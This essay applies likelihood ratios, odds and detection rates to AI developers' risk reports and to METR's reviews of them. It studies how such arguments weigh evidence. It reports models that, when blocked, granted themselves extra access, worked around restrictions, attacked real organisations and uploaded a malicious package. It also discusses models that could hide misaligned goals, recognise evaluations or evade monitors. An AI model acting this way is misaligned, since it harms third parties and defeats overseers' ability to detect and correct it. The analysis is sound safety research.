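# Aggregating many weak directional indicators in AI safety arguments

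## The question and the terms it needs

Companies that build advanced AI systems, and the outside bodies that check their work, publish arguments about whether a system is safe enough to use. These arguments often rest on a collection of observations, such as test scores, staff surveys and months without a serious incident, rather than on a decisive test or a calculated probability of disaster. Each observation gives some reason to think the system is safe, but none would settle the matter alone. Whether many weak reasons can add up to a strong one is an old problem in the theory of evidence, and doctors, courts and intelligence analysts face it too.

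Suppose a developer is about to release a new language model and publishes ten findings about it. The model seldom lied in an honesty test. Specialists who spent two weeks trying to provoke harmful behaviour found nothing serious. Most employees in a small survey judged that the model could not do a junior researcher's job. Three months of use inside the company passed without a serious incident. The previous model, trained in much the same way, behaved well. Staff read samples of the new model's written reasoning and saw no scheming. They also used tools to inspect its internal workings and found nothing alarming. The model failed most long tasks that required concealment. An outside evaluator broadly agreed with the developer. Early customers made few complaints. The developer does not rely on any single finding, but observes that all ten point the same way and concludes that the model's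 risk is very low.

What would justify that conclusion? Suppose all ten findings are true and the developer reported them honestly. The problem is that the developer has offered no rule for getting from the findings to the verdict.

An indicator is an observation that someone cites as evidence for or against a claim about an AI system. It is directional when people know which way it points but not how strongly. The staff survey is an example. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had concluded that its models posed very little risk from automating research. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined that conclusion in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. It found that most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work had become too easy to be informative, so the conclusion rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff members. Staff are more likely to answer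 "it can't do the job" if the model can't, so the direction is known. How much more likely depends on how well they judge what the model can do, which a count of their answers doesn't measure.

### Direction, probability and level of risk

The phrase "very low risk" tends to blur together three claims that need different support: that the evidence points towards safety, that the system is probably safe, and that the risk is below a stated level.

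Philosophers have long distinguished the direction in which evidence points from how probable it leaves a claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Confirmation* (2013) uses "relevance" for evidence that raises the probability of a claim, and the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's word "firmness" for evidence that leaves the claim more likely than not. Its example is a positive test for a very rare disease. Suppose, for illustration, that one person in 1,000 has the disease, and that the test comes out positive for 90% of the sick and 5% of the healthy. A positive result then raises the probability of disease from 0.1% to about 1.8%, so it is evidence of disease even though the patient is almost certainly well.

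New evidence can also point towards danger without overturning a favourable overall verdict. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

Direction does carry one strict requirement. If an observation raises the probability of a claim, then its absence must lower it. A developer cannot treat a clean search for misbehaviour as a sign that the model is safe and also treat a search that finds misbehaviour as a sign that the model is safe, on the ground that the search evidently works. At most one of those results can favour the claim. (The second may well favour a different claim, about the quality of the search.)

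Stating a level of risk requires more than the chance that something is wrong with the system. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) defines risk as the probability of harm combined with the severity of that harm, following ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international safety standard. A stated level therefore includes a kind of harm, a probability and usually a period. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) offers, only as a sketch, a threshold under which a system is unacceptable if it has at least a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths.

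"Probably safe" can fall far short of such a threshold. Suppose, with invented figures, that a reader is 95% sure the model is safe and thinks an unsafe model would have a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of causing an event of that size. The risk is then 0.05 × 0.001, or 5 in 100,000 per year, which is 500 times the threshold. To get below the threshold, the reader would have to be more than 99.99% sure the model is safe. Ten mildly reassuring findings might well make someone 95% sure, but it is much less obvious that they could make anyone 99.99% sure.

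### Odds and the likelihood ratio

The prior probability of a claim is the probability that a person gives it before considering a particular observation. Odds express a probability as a ratio, the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 80% corresponds to odds of 4 to 1.

The likelihood ratio measures the strength of an indicator. It is how many times more probable the observation is if the claim is true than if it is false. Write H for the claim, E for the observation and P(E | H) for the probability of E given H. Bayes's theorem, the basic rule for revising probabilities, gives

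P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E).

Writing out the same equation for "not H" and dividing one by the other removes P(E) and leaves

P(H | E) / P(not H | E) = [P(H) / P(not H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | not H)],

or, in words, the new odds are the prior odds times the likelihood ratio.

Suppose a reader gives odds of 4 to 1 that the model is safe, then learns of a test result that 80% of safe models and 40% of unsafe ones would produce. The likelihood ratio is 2, so the odds become 8 to 1, and the reader's probability that the model is safe rises from 80% to about 89%. These figures are illustrative, because nobody has a population of safe and unsafe frontier models on which to measure them.

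An indicator's strength as evidence depends only on its likelihood ratio. If 95% of safe models and 95% of unsafe models would produce a result, the ratio is 1 and the result is no evidence that a model is safe. An indicator favours a claim exactly when its ratio is above 1. We call an indicator directional when we know only that its ratio is above 1, so the ratio could be 1.01 or 100.

The starting odds, or prior, also matter. A more worried reader who began at odds of 1 to 4 would move, on the same result, to 1 to 2, and would still think the model more likely unsafe than safe. The two readers agree about the test and its strength but reach different verdicts, so a published verdict that leaves out its prior omits part of the reasoning behind it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that Bayesian philosophers disagree over how far reason alone fixes a prior. Some accept any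 prior that obeys the laws of probability, while others think that further principles narrow the choice, perhaps to a single value.

### Why good indicators agree

The multiplication extends to several indicators, with one ratio for each, if they are conditionally independent. Two indicators are conditionally independent if, once we know whether the claim is true, observing one doesn't change the probability of the other. In symbols, P(E₁ and E₂ | H) = P(E₁ | H) × P(E₂ | H), and the same must hold given "not H".

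Indicators that are independent in this sense can still be related, so agreement between them is not in itself a sign of redundancy, though people easily mistake it for one. For example, a parent thinks a child is as likely as not to have a fever, and owns two thermometers from different makers. Each gives the right answer nine times in ten, and each goes wrong for its own reasons (again, the figures are illustrative). Both will be right 81% of the time and both wrong 1% of the time, so they will agree 82% of the time. Two devices that gave their answers by coin toss would agree only half the time. The thermometers agree more often because the child's temperature affects both readings.

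The second thermometer still adds information. One reading of "fever" has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 / 0.1, or 9, and moves the parent from even odds to 9 to 1. The same reading from the other thermometer raises the odds to 81 to 1, a probability of nearly 99%.

If the parent instead uses one thermometer twice and it runs hot, it will run hot both times. The two readings will agree more often than readings from two separate thermometers, but the second will add very little evidence. The amount of agreement is therefore a poor guide to the amount of evidence. The faulty thermometer is a simple example of shared failure, in which one cause would make several indicators favourable even though the claim is false. The developer's remark that all ten findings point the same way doesn't show whether they are like readings from ten separate thermometers or ten readings from the same one.

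### Misalignment, risk reports and safety cases

The claim in the invented case is about misalignment, which means that a model pursues aims, or acts in ways, that its developer and users would reject if they understood them. In Anthropic's description, a model that powerful organisations use heavily, for instance to write large amounts of important code, might use its access to manipulate decisions or weaken security. It might do so because it pursues dangerous goals, either persistently or only in some situations, or because it makes a more innocent mistake where the stakes are high. Evidence about misalignment is mostly indirect. Touzet and colleagues explain that developers fit a current model to data by optimisation rather than assembling it from parts whose function they understand, so they have no blueprint of its internal logic in which to look up its aims.

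A risk report is a developer's published argument about how much risk its models pose. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) was an early one, written as practice for possible future obligations. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risk, commits the company to publishing one every three to six months. Each report is to set out the threats considered, the evidence about the models and the precautions in place, and to give conclusions about each threat and an overall assessment. The policy covers the overall assessment in a single sentence and prescribes no method for reaching it. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside commentary, identifies this assessment as one way in which risk reports go beyond system cards, the technical documents that developers publish with a new model. Outside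 evaluators have begun to write comparable documents. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, covering the AI agents that they use internally.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The method comes from safety engineering, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates its formal introduction to 1965, in the British nuclear industry. Buhl and colleagues give it four parts: the objective the system must meet, the argument that it does, the evidence for the argument, and the scope within which all this holds. The burden of proof lies with the developer, since the system counts as unsafe until the argument is convincing. Buhl and colleagues also insist that a safety case must explain why the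 relevant information is enough, rather than just collect it. By that standard, the ten findings are evidence but not yet a safety case, because they lack an argument.

Feakins and colleagues also argue that too many of the safety cases AI researchers have sketched so far infer safety from a failure to find problems at the time of release. The case for an aircraft's safety draws on tests, but also on engineering decisions made throughout its development. Several of the ten findings are failures to find something, so this criticism applies directly to them.

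### Why the numbers are usually missing

The obvious remedy would be a quantitative model that turns the indicators into a probability of harm. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes how to build one for attacks that AI makes easier. Modellers break an attack into factors, such as the number of attempts and the chance that each step succeeds. They estimate a baseline without AI and choose indicators, such as benchmark scores, that bear on particular factors. Experts then judge how much a given score should shift each factor, and a simulation carries their uncertainty through to a distribution for the total risk. The invented developer has skipped the experts' judgments, which would give each finding a weight.

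For misalignment that mapping is hard to supply. There is no record of catastrophes caused by misaligned models from which to compute a base rate. *Dark Speculation* (2025) contrasts AI with climate science, where researchers measure defined quantities such as temperature and sea level and have physical models that link them to outcomes. AI systems also change quickly, so researchers may learn little about a model from data on its predecessor. The threat models, or accounts of how harm would come about, are also disputed. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop of 22 experts, reports disagreement over both the structure of the scenarios and the values of their main parameters. The paper observes that nuclear engineers could estimate the probability of a reactor accident by splitting it into component failures because they could specify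 those failures in advance. This is not possible for a general-purpose system in an open-ended environment.

Dependence between parameters is hard to model, even for someone willing to try. The number of pairs grows much faster than the number of parameters, from ten pairs among five parameters to 45 among ten. Jackson and colleagues find that most current models assume independence, which they consider rarely justified. They also call it an open problem to select and combine test results, incident records and expert judgements in a principled way. They still see value in starting a model that nobody can finish, because the attempt reveals assumptions and gaps in the evidence. The developer's ten findings also form 45 pairs, and the findings in any pair might share a weakness.

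Without such a model, the developer's conclusion depends on four things. The first is the strength of the indicators, or how much less likely each finding would have been if the model were dangerous. The second is their dependence, or how far a single mistake or blind spot could have produced several of them at once. The third is their selection, which covers any process that made the ten published findings differ from all those the developer gathered or could have gathered. The fourth is the confidence required, which is higher for a release that could contribute to a catastrophe than for one whose errors the developer could reverse the next day.

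## How AI developers' risk reports combine indicators

Since October 2025, Anthropic has published a series of reports on the risk from misalignment in its own models. Like the invented developer with its ten findings, Anthropic starts from many observations and ends with a phrase such as "very low". But it explains far more of the reasoning in between, and has done so more formally over time, so readers can see which steps follow a rule and which rest on judgment.

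### Reassurance pathway by pathway

The pilot report by Bowman and colleagues covered the models Anthropic had deployed by the summer of 2025. They found a very low, but not fully negligible, risk that a misaligned model would act on its own in ways that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. They examined several pathways to such an outcome, most of which involved a model working inside Anthropic or a major government. For each pathway, they stated how much reassurance came from evidence about the model's capabilities, evidence about its goals and tendencies, Anthropic's ability to detect and respond to dangerous behaviour, and factors specific to that pathway.

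Under this arrangement, an indicator can give more reassurance about one harm than about another. Anthropic thought one body of evidence gave strong reassurance about pathways in which a model would have to act reliably over a long period while evading detection, but less about harm from a single action. A plain list of favourable findings, like the ten in the invented case, does not show that difference.

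In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed that the risk was low. It disagreed mainly about the possibility of misaligned reasoning that it called "instinctual".

In a later report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic named the mitigating factors for each of eight pathways and estimated how strong each factor was. It added four general claims that weigh against sabotage on every pathway. One was that the company's usual training methods would probably not, for now, produce a model that coherently pursues dangerous aims. METR (2026) again accepted the verdict that the risk was "very low", although it found several subclaims weak.

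Grades for separate factors do not determine how much protection the factors provide together. Suppose, with invented figures, that a factor graded "moderate" stops 70% of harmful attempts and that two factors graded "weak" stop 30% each. If the three fail independently, 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 15%, of attempts get past all of them. If every attempt that defeats the moderate factor also defeats the weak ones, 30% get through. If the weak factors stop exactly the attempts that the moderate one misses, none do. The same three grades, even with a percentage assigned to each, are therefore consistent with anywhere from 0% to 30% of attempts getting through. To narrow that range, a reader would have to know how much overlap there is between the attempts each factor stops.

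### Two pillars and an overall judgment

In April 2026 Anthropic assessed Claude Mythos Preview, a model that its staff used heavily for coding and other autonomous work and that a small number of outside customers could also use. A model can cause harm by one of the pathways only if it attempts a harmful action and the attempt succeeds, so Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) presents two assessments, called pillars. The first covers alignment, or how likely the model is to make such an attempt. The second covers monitoring and security, or how likely an attempt is to succeed despite the company's precautions.

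Several kinds of evidence support the alignment pillar:

- an audit of the model's behaviour
- a trial period of use inside the company
- checks on the training data and on the environments, or simulated tasks, in which the model trained
- experience with earlier models
- tests of covert capabilities, such as keeping secrets and reasoning in ways that a reader of the model's written thoughts would not see.

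The monitoring and security pillar draws on the design of the precautions, their measured effectiveness and coverage, and, again, the tests of covert capabilities.

Anthropic describes these sources as "often independent", but that description doesn't identify which ones are. It integrates the evidence into a conclusion for each pillar, applies both conclusions to six pathways, and then states an overall risk. The description of the method gives no weights for the sources and no formula for combining them.

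An error in the tests of covert capabilities would weaken both pillars at once. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 5% chance that the model conceals things much better than the tests indicate. If the tests are right, the chance of a harmful attempt is 1% and the chance that an attempt succeeds is 5%. If they are wrong, the clean behavioural record is weaker evidence of safety and the precautions are easier to defeat, so the chances are 20% and 60%. Averaging each pillar separately gives about a 2% chance of an attempt and an 8% chance of success, and multiplying these gives a risk of about 0.15%. Calculating the risk in each case and then taking the weighted average gives about 0.65%, more than four times as much. Separate pillars are a sensible way to organise the evidence, but multiplying their conclusions understates the risk whenever the same mistake would weaken both.

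Anthropic acknowledges the limits of individual indicators. It argues that its earlier models were widely used and could not reliably hide coherent misaligned goals, so warning signs would have appeared if any had been pursuing such goals. No such signs appeared, so Anthropic concludes that its development process tends to produce models without these goals, and Mythos Preview came from a broadly similar process. However, the capability jump from its predecessor to Mythos Preview was larger than in earlier releases, so the company gave this continuity argument less weight than before.

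Other evidence had similar limitations. Anthropic had tried to train misaligned models on purpose and found that small changes to its normal training did not readily produce coherent or subtle misalignment. But those experiments used models of the Claude Sonnet 4 generation, and the company said the difference in capability significantly limits how far the result generalizes. Anthropic also checked its training environments and fixed numerous faults, but it had not measured how many faults the check misses, and it knew of some that had been missed. Its monitoring during training found no sign of unexpected coherent goals and no clear deception unrelated to the task at hand, but it did find cases in which the model, when blocked, gave itself more access than it had been granted.

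Anthropic rated the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models", while also judging that Mythos Preview appeared to be the best-aligned model it had released. The two judgments are compatible because a more capable model that works with less supervision can be more dangerous even if it is less inclined to misbehave. Risk can therefore rise even when many indicators of good behaviour improve.

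Readers cannot check whether the discounts were large enough. Anthropic gave the continuity argument "less overall weight", and the assessed risk rose, but not enough to change the label. Without numbers for the old weight, the new weight or the boundary of "very low", they cannot tell whether the weakened argument should have raised the assessed risk further.

### Why nobody saw misaligned goals

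Much of the evidence in April had the form "we looked for coherent misaligned goals and did not see any". That could happen for three reasons: the model has no such goals, it has them and hides them, or it behaves badly only in circumstances that neither the tests nor ordinary use produced.

The clean record cannot by itself distinguish a model with no bad goals from one that hides them well, because either would produce it. If the concealment were perfect, the likelihood ratio between the two explanations would be exactly 1, however many tests the model passed. Ruling out concealment therefore requires other evidence, and Anthropic relied mainly on evidence about the model's capabilities. The company did not believe the model could deceive well enough to invalidate the rest of its evidence.

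The report described a hard case in which a model does nothing suspicious for many months after release, to avoid being caught. It conceded that good behaviour, even in high-stakes use, would not be enough to show alignment in that case. However, it argued that models up to the level of Opus 4.6 were very unlikely to adopt such a strategy without some intermediate failures that would have given warning. Limited work on the internal computations of recent models added some reassurance.

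This answer relies on concealment developing gradually. A model that is only partly able to hide its goals should slip up visibly before any model can hide them fully. That is plausible when each model is slightly better than the last. It is less reassuring for Mythos Preview because the step up in capability was so large.

Anthropic took a different approach to circumstances that had not come up. It accepted that bad patterns of behaviour could survive from early training or arise by accident later, and that nobody can be sure they have been removed for every situation. But it saw no reason to expect such behaviour to be strategic, covert or consistent across situations, so it did not expect significant harm at current levels of capability. Its remaining worry was that a lapse could coincide with a good opportunity to do damage, which it expected to be rare but possible.

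So the company's conclusion does not rest on the clean tests alone. The company rejects the possibility of concealment largely because of one group of capability tests, and it accepts the untested circumstances because of an argument about how bad they would be. I would trust a fourth or fifth clean behavioural test more if it bore on either judgment, and many such tests would not.

### From "unlikely" to "very unlikely"

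Anthropic's risk reports that cover other dangers as well as misalignment present the argument as numbered claims. In the February 2026 edition, *Risk Report* (2026), two months before the assessment of Mythos Preview, Claim 1 concerns prior expectations, such as experience with earlier models, and Claim 2 concerns the alignment assessment. In the August edition, *Risk Report* (2026), Claim 1 is that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. That edition describes the company's models as of 15 July 2026, the most capable of which were Mythos 5 and an unreleased system called Model 2.

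Anthropic now defined risk as the expected catastrophic harm from misalignment that its precautions fail to prevent. It divided misalignment into a known kind, which there is reason to think exists, and an unknown kind. The unknown kind is either pervasive, appearing across a broad range of inputs, or context-dependent, appearing on so few that testing could miss it. The risk from each kind is the probability that it occurs, times the harm if it does, times the share of that harm that remains after mitigation. The claims contain estimates of most of these terms, in words.

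| Kind of misalignment | Probability or expected harm | Mitigation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Known | Expected harm is low (Claim 2) | Likely (Claim 5) |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very unlikely to exist (Claim 3) | Somewhat likely (Claim 6) |
| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | Expected harm is low (Claim 4) | Likely (Claim 5) |

The commentator Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, accepts that the division and the multiplication are true by definition, but doubts that anyone can measure the terms. The formula still shows where the argument needs strong evidence. For pervasive misalignment, Anthropic considers mitigation only somewhat likely, so the argument depends almost entirely on Claim 3.

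Anthropic supports Claim 3 with four sub-claims. It judges this misalignment "unlikely" based on experience with earlier models, "somewhat unlikely" based on its experiments with deliberately harmful training, "somewhat unlikely" to have resulted from the particular training of these models, and "unlikely" based on the alignment assessment. The company concludes from these four judgments that the misalignment is "very unlikely".

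That step can be valid. Suppose, purely for illustration, that "unlikely" means a 10% probability and "somewhat unlikely" means 30%, and that each figure is what a reader should believe after seeing that one line of evidence. Suppose too that the four lines are conditionally independent and that the reader began at 50%. The odds of misalignment are then 1 to 9 after each "unlikely" and 3 to 7 after each "somewhat unlikely", and together they give

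(1/9) × (1/9) × (3/7) × (3/7) = 1/441,

a probability of about 0.2%.

But if the reader began at 10%, the same words would have the opposite effect. Evidence that left the reader at 10% would have changed nothing, and evidence that left them at 30% would have made misalignment look more likely. Two lines of evidence of the second kind would raise the probability from 10% to about 62%. Anthropic plainly does not mean this. It may intend experience with earlier models as the starting point and the other lines of evidence as reasons to go lower, which would fit how it listed that experience under its prior estimates in April. In that case the two phrases belong on different scales, since "somewhat unlikely" describes the strength of one line of evidence and "very unlikely" describes the final probability.

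The larger difficulty is that the four lines are not independent. The argument from earlier models assumes that Anthropic would have noticed severe, pervasive misalignment in them, and so assumes Claim 1. The alignment assessment is much weaker evidence if a model can deliberately undermine oversight. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if Claim 1 were false. Multiplying the four lines as above is therefore valid only if Claim 1 holds. The multiplication barely reduces the chance that a model is both misaligned and good at hiding it.

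The evidence for Claim 1 is that models perform poorly when testers ask them to reason opaquely, leave things out of their written reasoning, disguise their actions or choose when to act. Mowshowitz thinks the claim is probably true for now, but objects that all this evidence comes from evaluations, which a model with strong covert capabilities might recognise. Anthropic lists as limitations that covert capabilities may be stronger, and evaluation awareness more common, than it believes.

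### Why "very low" became "low"

According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's claims taken together lead to a risk of "very low", but the company chose "low" out of caution because it had become less certain. Anthropic still thought the evidence could plausibly support the older rating. The cybersecurity incidents behind the change involved Anthropic's own models. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that three models, one of them unreleased, had carried out cyberattacks during internal tests.

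These incidents were unfavourable evidence in themselves, and they also weakened other evidence. Mowshowitz points out that in one evaluation Anthropic's models had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times, and that the company learned of the resulting attacks only through a large retrospective review. It began the review after failures at OpenAI had led to a hack of the AI platform Hugging Face. Several of Anthropic's claims depend on the expectation that it would notice serious misbehaviour, so an unnoticed attack weakens every report of finding none, including reports from tests unrelated to the incident. The Hugging Face hack also reduced Anthropic's confidence in its argument from deliberately harmful training.

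The claims led to a rating of "very low", and it is reasonable to raise that to "low" to allow for general uncertainty about them. But this allowance is not part of the formula, and the multiplication doesn't determine how large it should be. Another assessor could accept every claim and keep "very low", or make a larger allowance and go above "low".

Mowshowitz agrees with the overall rating of "low" and adds an argument that needs no judgment about uncertainty. Anthropic's Claim 8 rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment, such as a backdoor planted in the training data, as "low". The total risk includes this risk, so it cannot be smaller. If "low" is a level above "very low", Claim 8 rules out a total of "very low", regardless of the other claims.

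Mowshowitz rejects Claim 7, that the threat modelling is sufficient. Anthropic considered eight pathways and argued that each was either unlikely or likely to be mitigated. Mowshowitz objects that the company had thought specifically about those eight. Its success in answering them would be good evidence about unforeseen dangers only if it had not prepared for them. The calculated total leaves out the risk from any pathway missing from the list.

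### What METR accepted and what it did not

METR published its assessment of the August misalignment argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked solely from Anthropic's internal version of the report and call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part, but it redacted nothing. METR says it changed some wording and points of clarification and method during the company's review, but none of its conclusions.

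Their best guess was that, as Anthropic had concluded, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July 2026. Unlike Anthropic, they attributed the low risk mainly to the limits of what the models could do, and gave much less credit to the safeguards or to alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

The August formula multiplies its factors, so the total is small if any one of them is small. Jurkovic and colleagues could therefore agree that the total is low without agreeing that misalignment is very unlikely. If the risk is low because the models' capabilities are limited, that reassurance weakens with every more capable model, and the many favourable indicators about the present models' behaviour will not replace it.

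The reviewers were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk if there were one, so a verdict of "low" may have a likelihood ratio close to 1, even if it is correct. Outside readers could not have solved this problem by studying the public report more closely, because Anthropic had withheld examples that led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

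METR's reviews of a separate argument, about the danger from AI that automates research, follow a similar pattern. METR (2026) accepted the February 2026 report's conclusion that the risk was very low but found the evidence inadequate to establish it. For the August report, METR had extensive non-public data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

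In each of these reviews, an outside body agreed with the developer. How much that agreement adds as a further favourable indicator depends on what the reviewers knew. A review based only on the developer's own report can expose bad reasoning, but it inherits any error in the underlying observations. The November review had access to other data, so it could in principle catch such errors too. An evaluator who accepts the verdict for its own reasons but finds the developer's argument inadequate adds a new reason for the verdict and weakens the old ones. A tally that records only "METR agreed" leaves out any such criticism of the developer's argument.

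The problem extends beyond Anthropic. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), writing in a personal capacity, argues that AI companies' claims about losing control of their systems are too vague to verify or disprove. She thinks no company's public safety claims adequately cover the important questions. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on them.

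Cotra therefore wants developers and outside investigators to publish much more of the underlying evidence before anyone concentrates on auditing the claims built on it. She argues that if an evaluator investigates a company and reports only a high-level judgment about overall risk, outsiders can hardly tell whether the investigation was any good.

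## What one indicator is worth and how independent ones add up

A reassuring finding can be worth almost nothing as evidence, because its strength depends on how often an unsafe model would produce the same result. Anthropic's reports on its cybersecurity incidents contain an example. The company had set its models capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the models connected to the internet, and they attacked real organisations. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026), Anthropic judged this closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models' written reasoning kept describing the targets as part of the simulation.

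By September, Anthropic had conceded in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said it believed. A model would write that it was in a simulation if it sincerely believed the internet was simulated, or if it was slanting the evidence so it could continue its task. The statement fits both explanations about equally well, so its likelihood ratio between them is close to 1.

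Researchers at the company then ran an experiment for which the two explanations predict different results. Claude Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. The researchers restarted the model from points in the recorded run and edited what it saw to make it clearer that the internet was real. If a sincere belief in the simulation had been driving the attack, weakening that belief should have made the attack rarer. The model did acknowledge possible harm more often, but its actions hardly changed until the evidence became unambiguous. By contrast, in a similar test, Claude Opus 4.7 went ahead significantly less often when the researchers added signs that nobody had authorised the attack. A reader can learn more from either result than from another page of the models' own explanations.

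How often unsafe models would produce a finding limits how strongly it can support safety. The likelihood ratio is at most 1 divided by the probability that an unsafe model would produce the finding, because the probability that a safe model would produce it cannot exceed 1. If half of all unsafe models would produce it, the ratio is at most 2, even if every safe model would too.

One of the invented developer's ten findings, three months without a serious incident, is weak evidence of safety because serious incidents are rare even for unsafe models. If, for illustration, 99% of safe models and 95% of unsafe models would get through three months without one, the likelihood ratio is 0.99 / 0.95, or about 1.04. It would take 56 independent findings of that strength to match a single finding with a ratio of 10. An incident would be fairly strong evidence of danger, since unsafe models would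 have one five times as often as safe ones (5% against 1%).

### Looking and finding nothing

Several of the ten findings report that somebody searched for a problem and did not find it. The value of such a report depends on the search. Write d for the chance that the search would have found the problem if it were there. If there is no problem, a search that raises no false alarms finds nothing with probability 1. If there is a problem, the search misses it with probability 1 − d. The likelihood ratio in favour of "no problem" is therefore

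1 / (1 − d).

The table applies the formula to a reader who starts, for illustration, with a 20% probability that the problem exists.

| Chance of finding the problem (d) | Likelihood ratio | Probability of a problem after a clean search |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 18% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 2.4% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.25% |

The ratio is most sensitive to d when d is close to 1. Raising d from 0.5 to 0.6 increases the ratio only from 2 to 2.5, while raising it from 0.9 to 0.99 increases the ratio from 10 to 100. A reader who is unsure how good the search was should average d before applying the formula. If d is equally likely to be 0.99 or 0.5, the average is 0.745 and the ratio is about 3.9. Averaging the two ratios, 100 and 2, would give 51, which is far too high because most of the chance of missing the problem comes from the case where d is 0.5.

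False alarms lower the ratio further. If a search raises a false alarm with probability f when there is no problem, the ratio for a clean result becomes (1 − f) / (1 − d). At d = 0.5 and f = 0.1, the ratio is 1.8, compared with 2 if there were no false alarms.

The size of a search is a poor substitute for d. If a model shows a bad behaviour in one run out of every 1,000, the runs are independent, and reviewers always recognise the behaviour, then reading 1,000 runs gives a 63% chance of finding at least one example and a ratio of about 2.7. Reading 3,000 gives a ratio of about 20. But if the behaviour appears only once in 100,000 runs, reading 1,000 gives a 1% chance of finding an example and a ratio of 1.01. A search that finds nothing can therefore be strong evidence against a common fault but almost no evidence against a rare one. If a fault appears only in circumstances the runs never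 included, d is zero, and reading more of those runs doesn't help.

### What Anthropic's transcript scans found

Anthropic's 2026 searches of its own records show how hard d is to estimate. In July, it reviewed the 141,006 runs in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet and found three incidents across six runs.

Anthropic had relied on AI agents to search the transcripts because there were so many and it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly, but the search missed some. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, staff found another set with internet access. It contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the same four incidents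 and no others of similar or worse severity.

The first scan caught three of four incidents, but four cases are too few to support an estimate that d was about 0.75 and that a clean result from such a scan would have had a ratio of 4. Even if they were a fair random sample, a standard 95% confidence interval for d would run from about 19% to 99%, and the corresponding ratios from about 1.2 to nearly 160.

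The four incidents are not a fair sample either. They are only the ones Anthropic knows about, and any that both searches missed would lower the first scan's success rate. All four came from exercises built by one outside partner, so they are weak evidence of how well the scan would have done on a different kind of failure. Anthropic also says the scan missed the January incident because it never covered that set of transcripts, not because it read the transcript and failed to recognise an attack. This means d was zero for runs outside the scan's coverage and may have been very high for runs within it, so a figure of 75% would not describe either group.

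The wider scan found all four incidents, but Anthropic already knew about them when it designed the search, so this was an easier test than finding something new. With so few cases, even a perfect score is compatible, at the same 95% level, with a d as low as 40% and a ratio of about 1.7. A developer could get a better estimate by hiding many varied, known problems among the transcripts and counting how many the search finds, although this would only measure detection of the kinds of problem someone had thought to plant.

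A clean result also covers only what the search was looking for. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described further cases that the company considered significantly less severe, such as Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website or working around a restriction to reach data. These cases don't contradict the September result, which concerned only incidents at least as bad as the four.

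Anthropic's pre-release audits had given no warning of misalignment this severe. Anthropic explains that it had never tested a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no intended solution within its scope. The audits therefore had almost no chance of finding misbehaviour that arises only in such an exercise. Their clean results had a likelihood ratio of about 1 for that kind of misbehaviour, regardless of how many other situations they covered.

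### A survey of 16 staff

The main difficulty with the staff survey behind Anthropic's February 2026 conclusion on automated research is the range of answers it offered. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR considered the survey's most important question to be whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher at the company within three months, given modest improvements to the software and tools around it. The most sceptical answer available was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%.

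Someone who thought the chance was 45% would therefore tick the same box as someone who thought it was one in 10,000. If all 16 staff had privately put it at 40%, all 16 answers would have supported Anthropic's claim. METR points out that these answers alone are compatible with a risk anywhere between 0% and 50%. It considers this a significant problem and the small sample a minor one. More people would have made the count more reliable, but even thousands of answers to the same question could not have shown that the chance was very low.

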